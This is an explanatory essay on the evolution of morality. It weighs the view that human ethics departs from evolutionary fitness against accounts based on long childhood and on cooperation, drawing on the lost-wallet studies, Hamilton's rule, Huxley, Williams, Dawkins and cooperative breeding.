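# Is human ethics a departure from evolutionary fitness, or a product of long childhood and cooperation?

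## What do the two accounts of human ethics claim?

Biologists, psychologists and philosophers who study the evolution of morality try to explain why people judge some acts wrong, keep promises to strangers, feel guilt when they break them, punish cheats, and sometimes care about people and animals that can never repay them. Natural selection shaped the brains that produce this behaviour, and it favours traits that lead to more descendants. Yet many of the acts people admire most leave the actor worse off.

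The departure account holds that moral sentiments lead people away from what natural selection favours. The rival account holds that, given the human past, we should expect people to have such sentiments. It has two compatible versions. The childhood account traces moral sentiments to the long dependence of human young on their carers. This dependence acted both through selection on infants and carers and through what children learn. The cooperation account traces moral sentiments to the advantage that agents gain from cooperating when they can predict or choose one another.

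In the 2019 study *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty by handing in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, said somebody must have lost it round the corner, and left. The wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and the owner's email address, with either no money or local currency worth US$13.45. Employees wrote to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the team also tried US$94.15, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger.

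Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the gap between wallets with and without money, since neither security cameras nor bystanders accounted for it. Employees were also 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people return wallets partly out of concern for the owner and partly because they don't want to see themselves as thieves.

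The finders were staff at a counter, though, and a passer-by on an empty street might behave differently. The rates also depend on how easily a finder can reach the owner. China had the lowest rate in the 2019 data, 7% for wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, turned in 660 moneyless wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. These wallets had a code for WeChat, a messaging app that Chinese people use far more than email, and finders reported 59.3% of them. The researchers warn against comparing the two rates directly because the designs differed.

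Suppose a clerk sends back ninety-four dollars that she could have kept. A defender of the departure account will point out that she gave up time and money for a stranger she will probably never meet again, and that this doesn't help her raise children. On the childhood account, she cares about the owner because humans descend from infants who survived on other people's attention and from carers who gave it, and because somebody taught her early on that other people's things are not hers. On the cooperation account, her honesty benefits her over a lifetime because people want partners who don't steal, and someone who is dishonest whenever she is alone will eventually be found out. The experiment can't show which account is right, because it measured money rather than offspring, and a dislike of feeling like a thief could come from selection, upbringing or both.

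### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, pass their differences on to their young, and leave more or fewer young because of them. Biologists measure an individual's fitness by its expected number of offspring. They call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the actor intends, so even an insect can be an altruist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to show why natural selection would be expected to eliminate altruism. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns its companions but draws the predator's attention to itself. Monkeys that keep quiet benefit from others' calls and run less risk, so they should leave more young until no callers remain.

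In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the biologist William Hamilton gave the best-known explanation of how helping others can evolve. He began with the uncontroversial case of parental care. A gene that makes a parent feed its young can spread because each offspring has a one-in-two chance of carrying a copy. Full siblings have the same chance, so a gene that makes its bearer feed them can spread too. More distant relatives count for proportionately less because they are less likely to carry a copy.

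Hamilton built a measure called inclusive fitness on this idea. It counts an individual's own offspring, minus those it owes to the help of others, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely it is related to those relatives. Suppose a bird raises three young, one of which survived only because her sister helped, and her own help lets the sister raise two more. Her inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (½ × 2) = 3. The subtraction prevents double counting, because the chick her sister saved counts toward the sister's inclusive fitness.

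The condition for altruism to spread, now known as Hamilton's rule, follows from the same bookkeeping. Selection favours help when

relatedness × benefit > cost,

with benefit and cost both in offspring. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene through recent common descent. (It is not overall genetic similarity, which is high between any two humans.) Say that an act costs the helper 0.2 offspring and gives the recipient 0.5:

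| Recipient | Relatedness | Relatedness × 0.5 | More than the cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.125 | No |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.0625 | No |
| Unrelated stranger | about 0 | about 0 | No |

A cousin would have to gain more than 1.6 offspring to justify the same sacrifice. Hamilton imagined organisms whose genes strictly fixed their behaviour. He expected that none would die for any single individual, but that each would die to save more than "two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

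The wallet's owner is in the bottom row of the table, so kinship cannot explain the clerk's behavior. But kinship is not the only way altruism can evolve. Hamilton himself noted in the 1970s that altruism needs those who receive help to be more likely than average to carry the gene for helping. Shared descent is the most common source of this correlation in nature, but anything else that brings helpers together would also produce it. The cooperation account depends on these other sources of correlation.

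### What selection favoured and what people want

Hamilton's summary is that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters because the reason a feeling evolved can differ from what the feeling aims at. A father who sits up all night with a feverish daughter is trying to get her well, whether or not he has heard of genes. His love is directed at her, though selection may well have favoured it because children with devoted parents survived more often.

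Philosophers distinguish biological altruism from psychological altruism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines as caring about others' welfare and deliberately benefiting them for their own sake. A feeling can be sincere and still have spread because it helped its bearers' genes. Sincere concern for children, for example, may be the most reliable way to get them fed. People who confuse the two kinds of altruism wrongly infer either that such a feeling must be secretly selfish or that selection cannot have produced a sincere one.

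The terms "adaptation" and "by-product" both describe a trait's history. An adaptation exists because it raised the fitness of those who had it. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour itself but that came with one it did favour. Blood, for example, is red because the molecule that carries oxygen is red, not because the colour helped anyone survive.

A proxy is something an agent wants for its own sake because wanting it once went with success on the measure that shaped the agent. For example, many birds feed whatever young they find in their nest. They do not need to recognise kin, because the young in a bird's nest are nearly always its own. The tendency to feed is an adaptation, and the chick in the nest is the bird's proxy for offspring. Cuckoos exploit this tendency, and a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is feeding the proxy but not its own offspring. Human tastes work in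 a similar way. A liking for fatty food served people well when fat was scarce, but serves them badly where fast food is easy to get.

Adaptations are often hard to tell from by-products. Darwin admitted in *The Descent of Man* that in many cases nobody could decide whether selection had produced a particular social instinct or whether the instinct followed indirectly from sympathy, reason, experience and imitation. Moral judgement raises the same question today. Most researchers treat the capacity to judge acts right or wrong as an adaptation that made groups more cohesive, but some regard it as a by-product of general intelligence. On their view, selection favoured the ability to reflect, and people make moral judgements because they have that ability.

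### Four things to explain

"Human ethics" is too broad for a single explanation. It includes at least four things, and an account that explains one well may fail to explain another.

- Care for the near and helpless: parents feeding infants, siblings protecting each other, adults picking up a crying child. Hamilton's rule covers a good deal of this without further help, so the departure account has least to offer here.
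- Fairness and promise-keeping: splitting a catch evenly, or paying a debt after the lender has lost the means to enforce it. The parties are often unrelated, so kinship won't do, and the cooperation account has its natural home here.
- Guilt and punishment. Guilt hurts the person who feels it, and punishing a cheat takes effort and invites revenge. Selection should have removed both unless they brought in something that outweighed the cost.
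- Impartial concern, meaning care for others that does not depend on kinship, group membership or expected return. A donor who sends money to a famine on another continent shows it. So does someone who gives up meat for the sake of animals.

The last item is the hardest for the childhood and cooperation accounts to explain, and the departure account looks strongest there, because the recipients are neither the donor's children nor anyone's prospective partners. The wallet example involves several items. The key brings in concern for a stranger, and the dislike of feeling like a thief falls under guilt.

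### The prisoner's dilemma

Theorists usually study fairness and promise-keeping through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The first player's payoffs are these, and the second player's mirror them:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

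Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who both reason this way earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Honesty about lost property can have the same structure. If a finder keeps a stranger's wallet, he gains the cash that the owner loses, but the owner also loses a key that is useless to the finder. Two people who would each return the other's wallet are therefore both better off than two who would not, even though each would gain on that occasion by keeping the wallet he found.

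The payoffs can also represent offspring, with players inheriting their choice instead of reasoning about it. If a fraction *p* of the population cooperates and pairs form at random, a cooperator averages 3*p* offspring and a defector averages 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every value of *p*. If half the population cooperates, defectors average 3 offspring and cooperators 1.5, and the cooperators' share of the population shrinks toward zero over the generations. The *Biological Altruism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same result with different payoffs ranked in the same order (20, 11, 5 and 0), and attributes it to the assumption of random pairing. Altruists can have as many offspring as defectors only if they meet other altruists more often than they would by chance.

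Defenders of the cooperation account therefore have to show what in human life made pairing non-random, or what made one person's choice depend on another's. If they can't, the game supports their opponents, because a sincere cooperator among strangers then repeatedly gets a payoff of zero.

### How both accounts can be true

The two accounts can both be true, although people often argue as if one had to be false. The departure account is mainly a claim about how moral feelings affect fitness now, while the childhood and cooperation accounts are claims about where those feelings came from. A feeling could have raised fitness for a hundred thousand years and still lower it today.

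In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, the philosopher William FitzPatrick describes one way that concern for others might have evolved. If early humans had little friendly contact with outsiders, nearly everyone they could help was a relative or a likely reciprocator. A simple concern for whoever was at hand would then have brought the same benefits as a more selective one while using fewer resources. In a world of charity appeals, the same disposition leads people to give money to others who will never repay them. The concern would have originated as an adaptation, even though its present effects depart from evolutionary fitness. FitzPatrick rightly adds that this whole area remains largely speculative. It is much easier to model how a feeling could have evolved than to find evidence that it did evolve that way.

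Some Victorians held both views. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally, agreed that morality had an evolutionary basis. But according to Wilson (2009), in *Darwinian Morality*, Huxley also thought that the struggle to exist at the expense of others was opposed to morality, and that ethics required people to reject it.

The two accounts contradict each other if either is overstated. One extreme claim is that selection never favoured moral feelings, so they are purely an accident. Evidence that guilt or fairness once increased fitness would refute this. The opposite extreme is that moral feelings still serve fitness wherever they appear. A person who deliberately has no children in order to work for strangers is hard for that view to explain, and contraception is the example usually cited. Between these extremes, the accounts disagree only in degree, and the disagreement varies across the four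 items listed.

The word "by-product" adds to the confusion because some people use it to mean only that ethics arose from childhood and cooperation, while biologists also mean that selection did not favour the feelings themselves. That may well be false for cooperative feelings. If people who felt guilt kept their partners and so raised more children, then guilt is an adaptation to cooperative life. Tenderness towards a puppy is more likely to be a by-product, since a strong response to infants could produce it even if puppies had never affected anyone's fitness.

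### Darwin's hive-bees

People have moral feelings whichever account is right, but the choice between the accounts matters when we ask about minds with a different past. Darwin thought that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including the affections between parents and young, would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached the human level. He traced animals' pleasure in company to those same affections, because the social instinct seemed to him to develop when the young stay a long time with their parents. He did not expect every conscience to agree with ours. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

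The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution. Darwin replied that human societies had often responded to the same population problem with female infanticide, so he doubted that the bees would find a gentler way. Darwin relied on Victorian hearsay about "savages", but the disagreement is real. Sidgwick expects the bee to use reason to overcome its inherited instincts, while Darwin expects it to use reason to judge which of those instincts is more enduring.

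The accounts lead to different expectations about the ethics of a non-human mind, such as an intelligent social insect or an AI system. If human ethics is mostly an accident of proxies that drifted from their original use, there is little reason to expect another mind to develop anything similar. If it depends on a long childhood among attentive carers, similarity depends on whether the other mind had something that served the same function. The cooperation account offers the most hope of overlap, because the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are the same for any player. Even so, it predicts fairness only among agents who have something to offer or to fear from one another, which would exclude the bees' brothers because they were no use to the hive.

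According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of the beehive moral. But explaining why a creature would feel bound to kill its brothers does not imply that it ought to. David Hume had argued more generally, a century earlier, that no statement about how things are entails, by logic alone, a statement about how they ought to be. Even *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, a forum essay that treats evolution as the source of ethics, sets aside the question of what gives an "ought" its authority. Likewise, the clerk's honesty about the wallet would not be right just because it was an adaptation, or foolish just because it lowered her fitness.

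Philosophers also disagree about whether an evolutionary origin gives people grounds to doubt a moral belief. Neither account covers the possibility that some people believe distant suffering matters because they thought about it and saw that it does, much as they came to believe things about physics that no ancestor needed to know.

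## Do humans act against their own fitness?

The classic statement of the departure account is *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture that Thomas Henry Huxley gave at Oxford in 1893. Huxley called nature's general course of change the "cosmic process" and thought its main feature among living things was a struggle for existence. He argued that goodness requires conduct opposed in every respect to what wins this struggle. A good person shows restraint where the struggle rewards self-assertion, and helps competitors instead of pushing them aside. Huxley concluded that societies make ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

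Some of Huxley's contemporaries expected competition to improve society as it had improved plants and animals. He replied that "fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, so if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. He agreed that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral ones had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does.

Huxley compared society to a walled garden in the Prolegomena, the introduction he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894. The gardener protects plants from frost, crowding and weeds, and if he stopped work the weeds would soon take over. Some readers thought it absurd that nature should produce something opposed to itself. Huxley answered that when a man tries to snap a piece of string, his right arm works against his left, though both draw on the same source of energy. The preface to *Evolution & Ethics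 and Other Essays* calls the opposition an "apparent paradox" and insists that it is true.

Huxley's full position is milder than the lecture suggests. He traced social feeling partly to the affection between parents and children, which he thought the long human infancy had strengthened, and still more to people's tendency to copy one another's emotions. In his view, groups whose members restrained themselves worked together better and outcompeted other groups. Ethics therefore agrees with the cosmic process in competition between societies but opposes it in competition within a society. He also thought people could follow the golden rule only if their society protected them by punishing offenders, which itself breaks the rule. His explanation of how ethics began is close to the childhood and cooperation accounts, but he departs from them in holding that a moral person gives up advantages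 that selection would reward.

### Williams and Dawkins

The evolutionary biologist George Williams thought Huxley had judged nature too favourably. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, Williams (1988) described natural selection as a process that maximises "short-sighted selfishness", and gave examples. When a male langur monkey takes over a group of females, he often kills their unweaned infants, because a mother who stops nursing soon becomes fertile again. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8% of the young. When animals seem generous, Williams wrote, biologists usually find that they are helping relatives, being manipulated by another animal, or getting something in return.

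Williams argues that selection could produce people who give to strangers, and even to animals, because it has no foresight. It favours whatever spreads genes now, and the result may later have quite different uses. The human hand can turn a doorknob because our ancestors' hands evolved to grip and rotate around branches. Similarly, abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and making deals can serve people who are neither relatives nor partners. On this view, impartial concern is a by-product. In his *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"* (1988), Williams called morality "an accidental capability" of a process that normally opposes it.

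Williams also disagreed with the philosopher Peter Singer, who thought that anonymous blood donation revealed an altruism that evolution could not explain. Williams replied that selection cannot favour truly altruistic acts but can favour the ability to talk other people into them, so a donor who responds to a public appeal is, biologically, a victim of manipulation. This explains why people make appeals, but it explains less well why anyone responds. If people who responded had regularly left fewer offspring, selection should have made later generations harder to persuade. Williams therefore needs another reason why people stayed persuadable. Perhaps listening to others usually increased fitness, or perhaps mass appeals are too recent to have affected our evolution much.

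In *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, the theologian John Cobb (1988) objected to the moral verdict, arguing that concern for kin is not inherently evil and that people should try to extend their sense of kinship to the whole human race. Williams answered that selection for helping kin also favours the neglect or abuse of stepchildren. Williams is right that the same process can produce both devotion and cruelty, but he uses "selfish" to describe the spread of genes, not anyone's motives.

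Richard Dawkins ended a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with the most famous statement of the departure account: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." Dawkins calls anything that gets itself copied a replicator. Genes are replicators, and so are memes, which are things like tunes or religious beliefs that spread from mind to mind. He thought humans can rebel because they have conscious foresight, which genes lack. The writer Arnon Grunberg, in *Rebellion*, quotes him as saying that we rebel "in a small way every time we use contraception".

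Whether people act against their own fitness depends on whether we judge by their aims, their actions, or how many descendants they leave. For example, someone who never thinks about genes might still have ten children.

### What people aim at

Before the 1980s, biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness. The models predicted a good deal of behaviour, but few biologists thought they described what goes on in an animal's head. In the late 1980s the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that brains contain many separate adaptations, which respond to things that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates, territory and offspring. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has popularised the point that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An animal eats because it is hungry. A dragonfly's brain is too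 small to calculate its fitness, and a larger one would use more energy than the calculation could gain. Even for early humans, a firm liking for food and children was probably safer than a calculation that could go wrong.

*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a thought experiment to make the same point about modern people. A treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. Parents who wanted to spread their DNA would refuse the treatment because it would end the family's genetic line, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually welcome it.

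Nearly everyone would be horrified by an offer to kill them now and use their atoms to build a being that does nothing except spread their genes as effectively as physics allows. A person who ultimately wanted inclusive fitness would consider it close to the best offer imaginable. People would also refuse to exchange their enjoyment of scenery and paintings for a mechanical process that found safe places to live just as well, even if their chances of finding a mate stayed the same.

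One reasonable objection is that any small change in human psychology that greatly increased fitness would presumably have spread already by selection. Perhaps people who loved their children and enjoyed a good view left more descendants than people who tried to work out gene frequencies, so not wanting fitness may be part of what made us fit. This is probably true, but it explains why people do not aim at fitness rather than showing that they do.

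People who care about their bloodline come closest to having inclusive fitness as a goal. Aristocrats have cared a lot about heirs, and some people today insist that they want their genes to continue. But an heir to the name and the house is still a proxy for fitness. A duke who would rather have one acknowledged son than fifty unknown ones does not have inclusive fitness as his goal.

### What people do

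People could still behave as if they were maximising fitness without having it as a goal, and much human behaviour fits that description. Most people want sex, many want children, and parents put years of effort into raising their children. The departure account depends on cases in which people could have had more descendants and chose not to.

Contraception, the usual example of humans acting against their own fitness, does not always lower it. Williams, following the biologist Robert Trivers, points out that parents leave the most descendants by balancing the number of young against what each one receives. A mother with a two-year-old may raise more surviving children by waiting than by becoming pregnant at once. Contraception lowers fitness when the couple could have raised another child to adulthood without endangering the others. Many couples in rich countries could do so but stop at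 two children, one or none.

Sperm banks are better evidence, because a donor might have many children without having to feed any of them. A man who wanted to maximise his offspring would pay a bank to take his sperm, yet banks have to pay donors. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement adds that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than to donate sperm, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. There were no sperm banks while humans were evolving, so men did not evolve a desire to donate to them. They inherited mainly a desire for sex, which donating does not satisfy.

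How much adoption reduces fitness also depends on what the couple would otherwise have done. Hamilton's rule gives no weight to the benefit to an unrelated child, so any loss of offspring outweighs it. A couple who cannot have children may give up only the help they could have given to nieces and nephews. A fertile couple who adopt instead of having another child of their own give up more. In both cases the parents love the child who lives with them, and they may feel the same whether or not the child carries their genes.

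Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices like condoms go back at least 5,000 years and that many peoples knew of herbal methods of birth control. Modern methods are far more reliable, so they have probably widened an old gap between sex and reproduction.

### How many descendants result

Cannell mentions ancient contraception as part of a case against the departure account. If human desires had turned disastrously against reproduction, he argues, humans would be rare or extinct. Instead, they outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than four orders of magnitude, that is, more than ten thousand to one. Nor have archaeologists found the ruins of earlier species that became too clever to reproduce. He concludes that human intelligence was an enormous success for evolution, whatever people think they are doing when they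 have children. (He wrote in answer to people who use the human case to predict how AI training will go wrong.)

The total is impressive, but we can infer little from it about why people behave as they do. One commenter on Cannell's essay measured success by a species' total body mass and found that only cattle do better than humans. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, so we can't infer what cattle want from the size of the herd. Cannell also admits that our own survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if intelligence had ended reproduction. He therefore points to the absence of ruins from other species, which people could have found if any had failed in this way.

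Another objection is that Cannell counts the wrong thing. Within a population, selection makes some genes more common relative to others, whether or not the total grows. A two-gene example in the discussion under his essay shows why this matters.

Suppose that carriers of gene A have 1.05 times as many offspring as everyone else, perhaps because they take more than their share of some common resource. The damage lowers everybody's output, which we multiply by (1 − 0.2*p*), where *p* is the fraction of the population carrying A. Assume for simplicity that each child has one parent and inherits that parent's version of the gene, and that without A the population exactly replaces itself. In the next generation, A's share is

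*p*′ = 1.05*p*(1 − 0.2*p*) / [(1 + 0.05*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*)] = 1.05*p* / (1 + 0.05*p*).

The damage falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so however large it is, A's share still rises in every generation. The size of the population changes by a factor of (1 + 0.05*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*).

| Share carrying A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Population change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
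| 1% | 1.048 | 0.998 | −0.15% |
| 10% | 1.029 | 0.980 | −1.5% |
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.900 | −7.8% |
| 100% | 0.840 | – | −16% |

Starting from 1%, gene A reaches half the population after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188. Once everyone has it, the population shrinks by 16% a generation, halving roughly every four. A gene B with the opposite effects, which slightly harms its carriers and helps everyone, would die out even though it made the population grow. If selection favoured total numbers, B would spread.

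Defenders of the total count replied that it was perverse to call a gene successful if it reached 100% of a population while cutting that population from a million to ten. They also pointed out that a gene like A may destroy the groups that carry it, so selection between groups or species works against it. This does happen, but selection within a species is usually much stronger, and it can spread A to every member before selection between groups has any effect.

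Cannell insists that his argument holds under any definition of evolutionary success on which humans score above zero. That answers the charge that he miscounted, but it supports only the modest conclusion that human desires have not wiped the species out. Few defenders of the departure account say otherwise. They claim that individuals knowingly have fewer descendants than they could, and a species can reach billions even if many of its members do that.

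Falling birth rates fit this claim. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave a rough world average of 2.3 children per woman, compared with about 2.1 for a stable population, and noted that many developed countries were already below 2.1. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement describes birth rates as falling. If women in a country average 1.5 children, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, ignoring migration. Scarcity can hardly be the main explanation, since people in rich countries have more food and better medicine than their ancestors had and still have fewer children.

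### Does selection have a target?

Other critics of the departure account say that fitness was never a target to depart from. They argue that fitness measures how strongly selection acts, while selection always favours particular traits, such as long fur in a cold climate or short fur in a warm one. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote may spread under some conditions but lose out under others to bacteria that save the energy. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports the point about measurement, arguing that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each of the four definitions it compares, including inclusive fitness. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

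On this view, humans inherited many separate drives, which selection favoured at different times and for different reasons, and people still act on most of them. They explore, compete for status, make art and bring up children. A modern reader of Homer can easily understand what the characters want. The desire for descendants and the desire for paintings are both old, so one did not suddenly replace the other.

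People have also long limited the size of their families. Foragers had fewer children than they physically could, and Williams notes that parents in some small-scale societies killed newborns often enough to affect the size of the population. If people have always controlled their numbers, contraception looks less like a sudden break with the past.

But this evidence is ambiguous, because the old practices may have raised fitness. A forager who could carry and feed only one small child at a time might have raised more children to adulthood by spacing births, and even infanticide could sometimes have had that effect. The same explanation does not work for a well-off couple who stop at one child because they want to travel.

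There is also a reply to the fur example. As the climate changes, selection can consistently favour the rule "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". A full enough list of such rules would amount to "do whatever leaves more descendants here". No animal could carry the whole list in its brain or genes, so each has only a few workable parts of it. On this view, fitness is a fair summary of what those parts have in common. The forum essay *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises a different objection, that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and arguably more of them than humans. This does not seem to be a problem for claims that are only about people.

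The critics are right that natural selection has no wishes, so nobody can disobey it, and Dawkins's "rebel" is only a figure of speech. But the departure account requires only that desires which once tended to produce more descendants now often produce fewer, and we can check that by counting children.

### Is selection now favouring a stronger wish for children?

If people differ in how much they want children, and the difference is partly genetic, selection should favour a stronger desire for them. This desire matters more now that reliable contraception exists, because wanting sex is no longer enough to produce children. Several commenters on Cannell's essay expect people with this desire to become more common, and Cannell argues that if other mechanisms failed, genes for consciously seeking descendants would spread.

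The speed is less certain. A gene with the same 5% advantage as gene A needs 94 generations to go from 1% of the population to half of it, which is about 2,350 years at 25 years a generation. To spread that far in ten generations, the gene would have to give its carriers about 58% more children than everyone else. A tendency that many common genes already influence could shift sooner, because the change would not depend on a rare gene spreading.

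Culture can change quickly. The Amish have large families, but their children learn Amish ways from parents and neighbours, and they can also leave. Earlier generations did not need to want children in order to have them, which weakens one commenter's argument that evolution would have produced a stronger wish for children long ago if it easily could. The same commenter made a better point that birth rates have fallen within a few generations in one society after another, and that outside influence has affected even communities with strong beliefs about large families.

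Selection can favour a stronger wish for children only if many people now want fewer children than would maximise their number of descendants. A modern trend toward wanting children would therefore not support the claim that people already serve their fitness.

### Which moral acts lower fitness?

Contraception shows that human desires can conflict with fitness, but not that ethics causes the conflict. A couple may use it to protect their careers, savings or sleep, and a selfish couple has as much reason to use it as a conscientious one. Likewise, a man who never thinks of donating to a sperm bank is not showing moral restraint. The clearest evidence that people act against their fitness concerns pleasure, comfort and ambition, whereas Huxley's claim was about goodness.

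To test that claim, we have to ask of each moral act whether the person would otherwise have had more surviving descendants, or helped relatives to have more. Some acts plainly reduce fitness in this sense. A nun who remains celibate so that she can nurse strangers gives up children she might have had, and so does someone who stays childless to work for a cause. A young man who drowns while rescuing somebody else's child loses all his future offspring. A couple who adopt an unrelated orphan instead of having another baby also reduce their fitness, but by less.

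Gifts are harder to judge, because an act can be a real sacrifice to the person who makes it and have almost no effect on fitness. Williams treats anonymous donations of money or blood as acts that selection cannot favour, and when food was scarce, giving a meal to a stranger could have meant one less for one's own child. But a donor in a rich country who has already decided to have two children will probably have two whether or not she gives a tenth of her income to distant strangers. The gift may not reduce the number of her descendants at all, unless it leaves her children or other relatives with less help than they needed. Giving blood usually takes even less from the donor, because her body replaces it.

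Many other moral acts probably raise fitness, above all care for one's own children. Honesty towards neighbours and workmates may do so too, if the cooperation account is right. Some moral codes include a duty to have a large family. Huxley was therefore wrong to claim in his lecture that goodness is opposed to evolutionary success "in all respects". Part of the reason is in his own introduction, where he traces the beginnings of morality to the family and to the success of groups whose members held together.

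## Did a long childhood make humans care for others?

The American philosopher John Fiske argued in *The Meaning of Infancy* (1883) that morality began with the helplessness of human babies. He got the idea from Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and once tried to rear an orphaned orang-utan. At three months the animal still could not feed itself or walk without help. Its infancy was much longer than a calf's but far shorter than a child's, and Fiske could not remember any naturalist mentioning the difference.

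Fiske thought intelligence had caused the long human childhood. A newly hatched flycatcher can snap at a fly because it does so few things in its life that the nerve connections for them can form inside the egg. An animal with a more varied life needs too many connections for them all to form before birth, so the rest form afterwards, while somebody looks after it. As our ancestors became more intelligent, their infancy grew longer. Parents who cared for a child for years stayed attached to it and, eventually, to each other. Families formed and grew into clans, and the clans whose members put the common interest before their own prevailed over the rest. Fiske wrote that "the rude beginnings of human morality" came from this subordination of private wishes.

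Fiske also suggested that altruistic feeling started between mother and infant and then spread to other relationships. He said little about why it would spread, and the infant's only role in his account is to need help. He believed that evolution had been working towards man all along, which few biologists now accept. Later versions of the childhood account drop that belief and include much more about the infant and the people besides its parents who looked after it.

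### How human childhood differs from a chimpanzee's

Human children take longer than young chimpanzees to become independent, yet human mothers have shorter gaps between births. The human figures below come from hunter-gatherers because their diets and death rates are more like those of our distant ancestors than ours are.

| | Human foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Age at weaning | about 2.5 years | about 4.5 years |
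| Time between births | about 3.7 years | about 6.7 years |
| Age at which the young produce as much food as they eat | at least 15 years | 5 to 7 years |
| Share of lifetime food production that comes after age 30 | 66% | 21% |

The weaning and birth figures come from Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026), who put the chimpanzee values about 80% above the human ones in *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, puts independence at seven years for chimpanzees and at least fifteen for humans. *The importance of elders* puts chimpanzee self-sufficiency at age five and is the source of the figures for food production after thirty.

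A chimpanzee mother can usually concentrate on one offspring, because the last one is feeding itself by about the time the next is born. A human forager who gave birth every 3.7 years and supported each child until fifteen would have about four dependants at once if they all lived (15 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 4). *The tempo of human childhood* explains that human children stop nursing years before their teeth can cope with an adult diet, so somebody has to prepare special food for them. Cerrito and colleagues estimate that, without food from others, women would have to space their births about eight years apart.

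The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, in an interview for NOVA's *The Evolution of Motherhood*, said that raising a child to nutritional independence takes about 13 million calories, far more than a mother could provide alone. Over eighteen years, that is nearly 2,000 calories a day. The age of independence varies with the food available. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, some young children gather more in a day than they could eat when fruit is easy to reach, but they can't do so every day or with every food.

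Anthropologists disagree about who makes up the shortfall. Some emphasise fathers and other men, and others grandmothers, who can live for decades after having their last child. Data from some forager societies do not support the idea that grandmothers are the main providers. The same data suggest that most couples will sometimes need food from outside the family because of illness, bad luck in hunting or having several children. In the societies that *The importance of elders* compares, food flows mainly from older people to younger ones.

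Researchers also disagree about why childhood became so long. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* lists several possibilities: a long childhood may be a by-product of a long lifespan, give children time to learn difficult ways of getting food, or let them exchange foods that are easy to get for ones that are hard to get. Cerrito and colleagues attribute children's slow growth mainly to the large human brain. All of these explanations are compatible with the childhood account, which requires only that children depended on several people for years.

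### What infants had to do

In cooperative breeding, individuals other than the parents, called alloparents, regularly help to feed and protect the young. According to Hrdy's cooperative breeding hypothesis, apes whose young mature so slowly and need so much care could not have evolved without such help. She also counts fathers as helpers, because chimpanzee mothers do nearly all the work of raising their young. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (2020), Hrdy and Burkart reconstruct what followed, though they admit that their reconstruction is speculative.

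The account begins about two million years ago with *Homo erectus*, an early human species, in a part of Africa where the climate was getting drier and rain was unreliable. Mothers who could count on others for food were able to wean early and conceive again sooner. Living people provide some evidence for this step. Hrdy writes in Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* that mothers let others hold their newborns in every hunter-gatherer society with records on the subject. In traditional societies with high child mortality, children were more likely to survive if alloparents, people other than the parents who help raise a child, helped to feed them.

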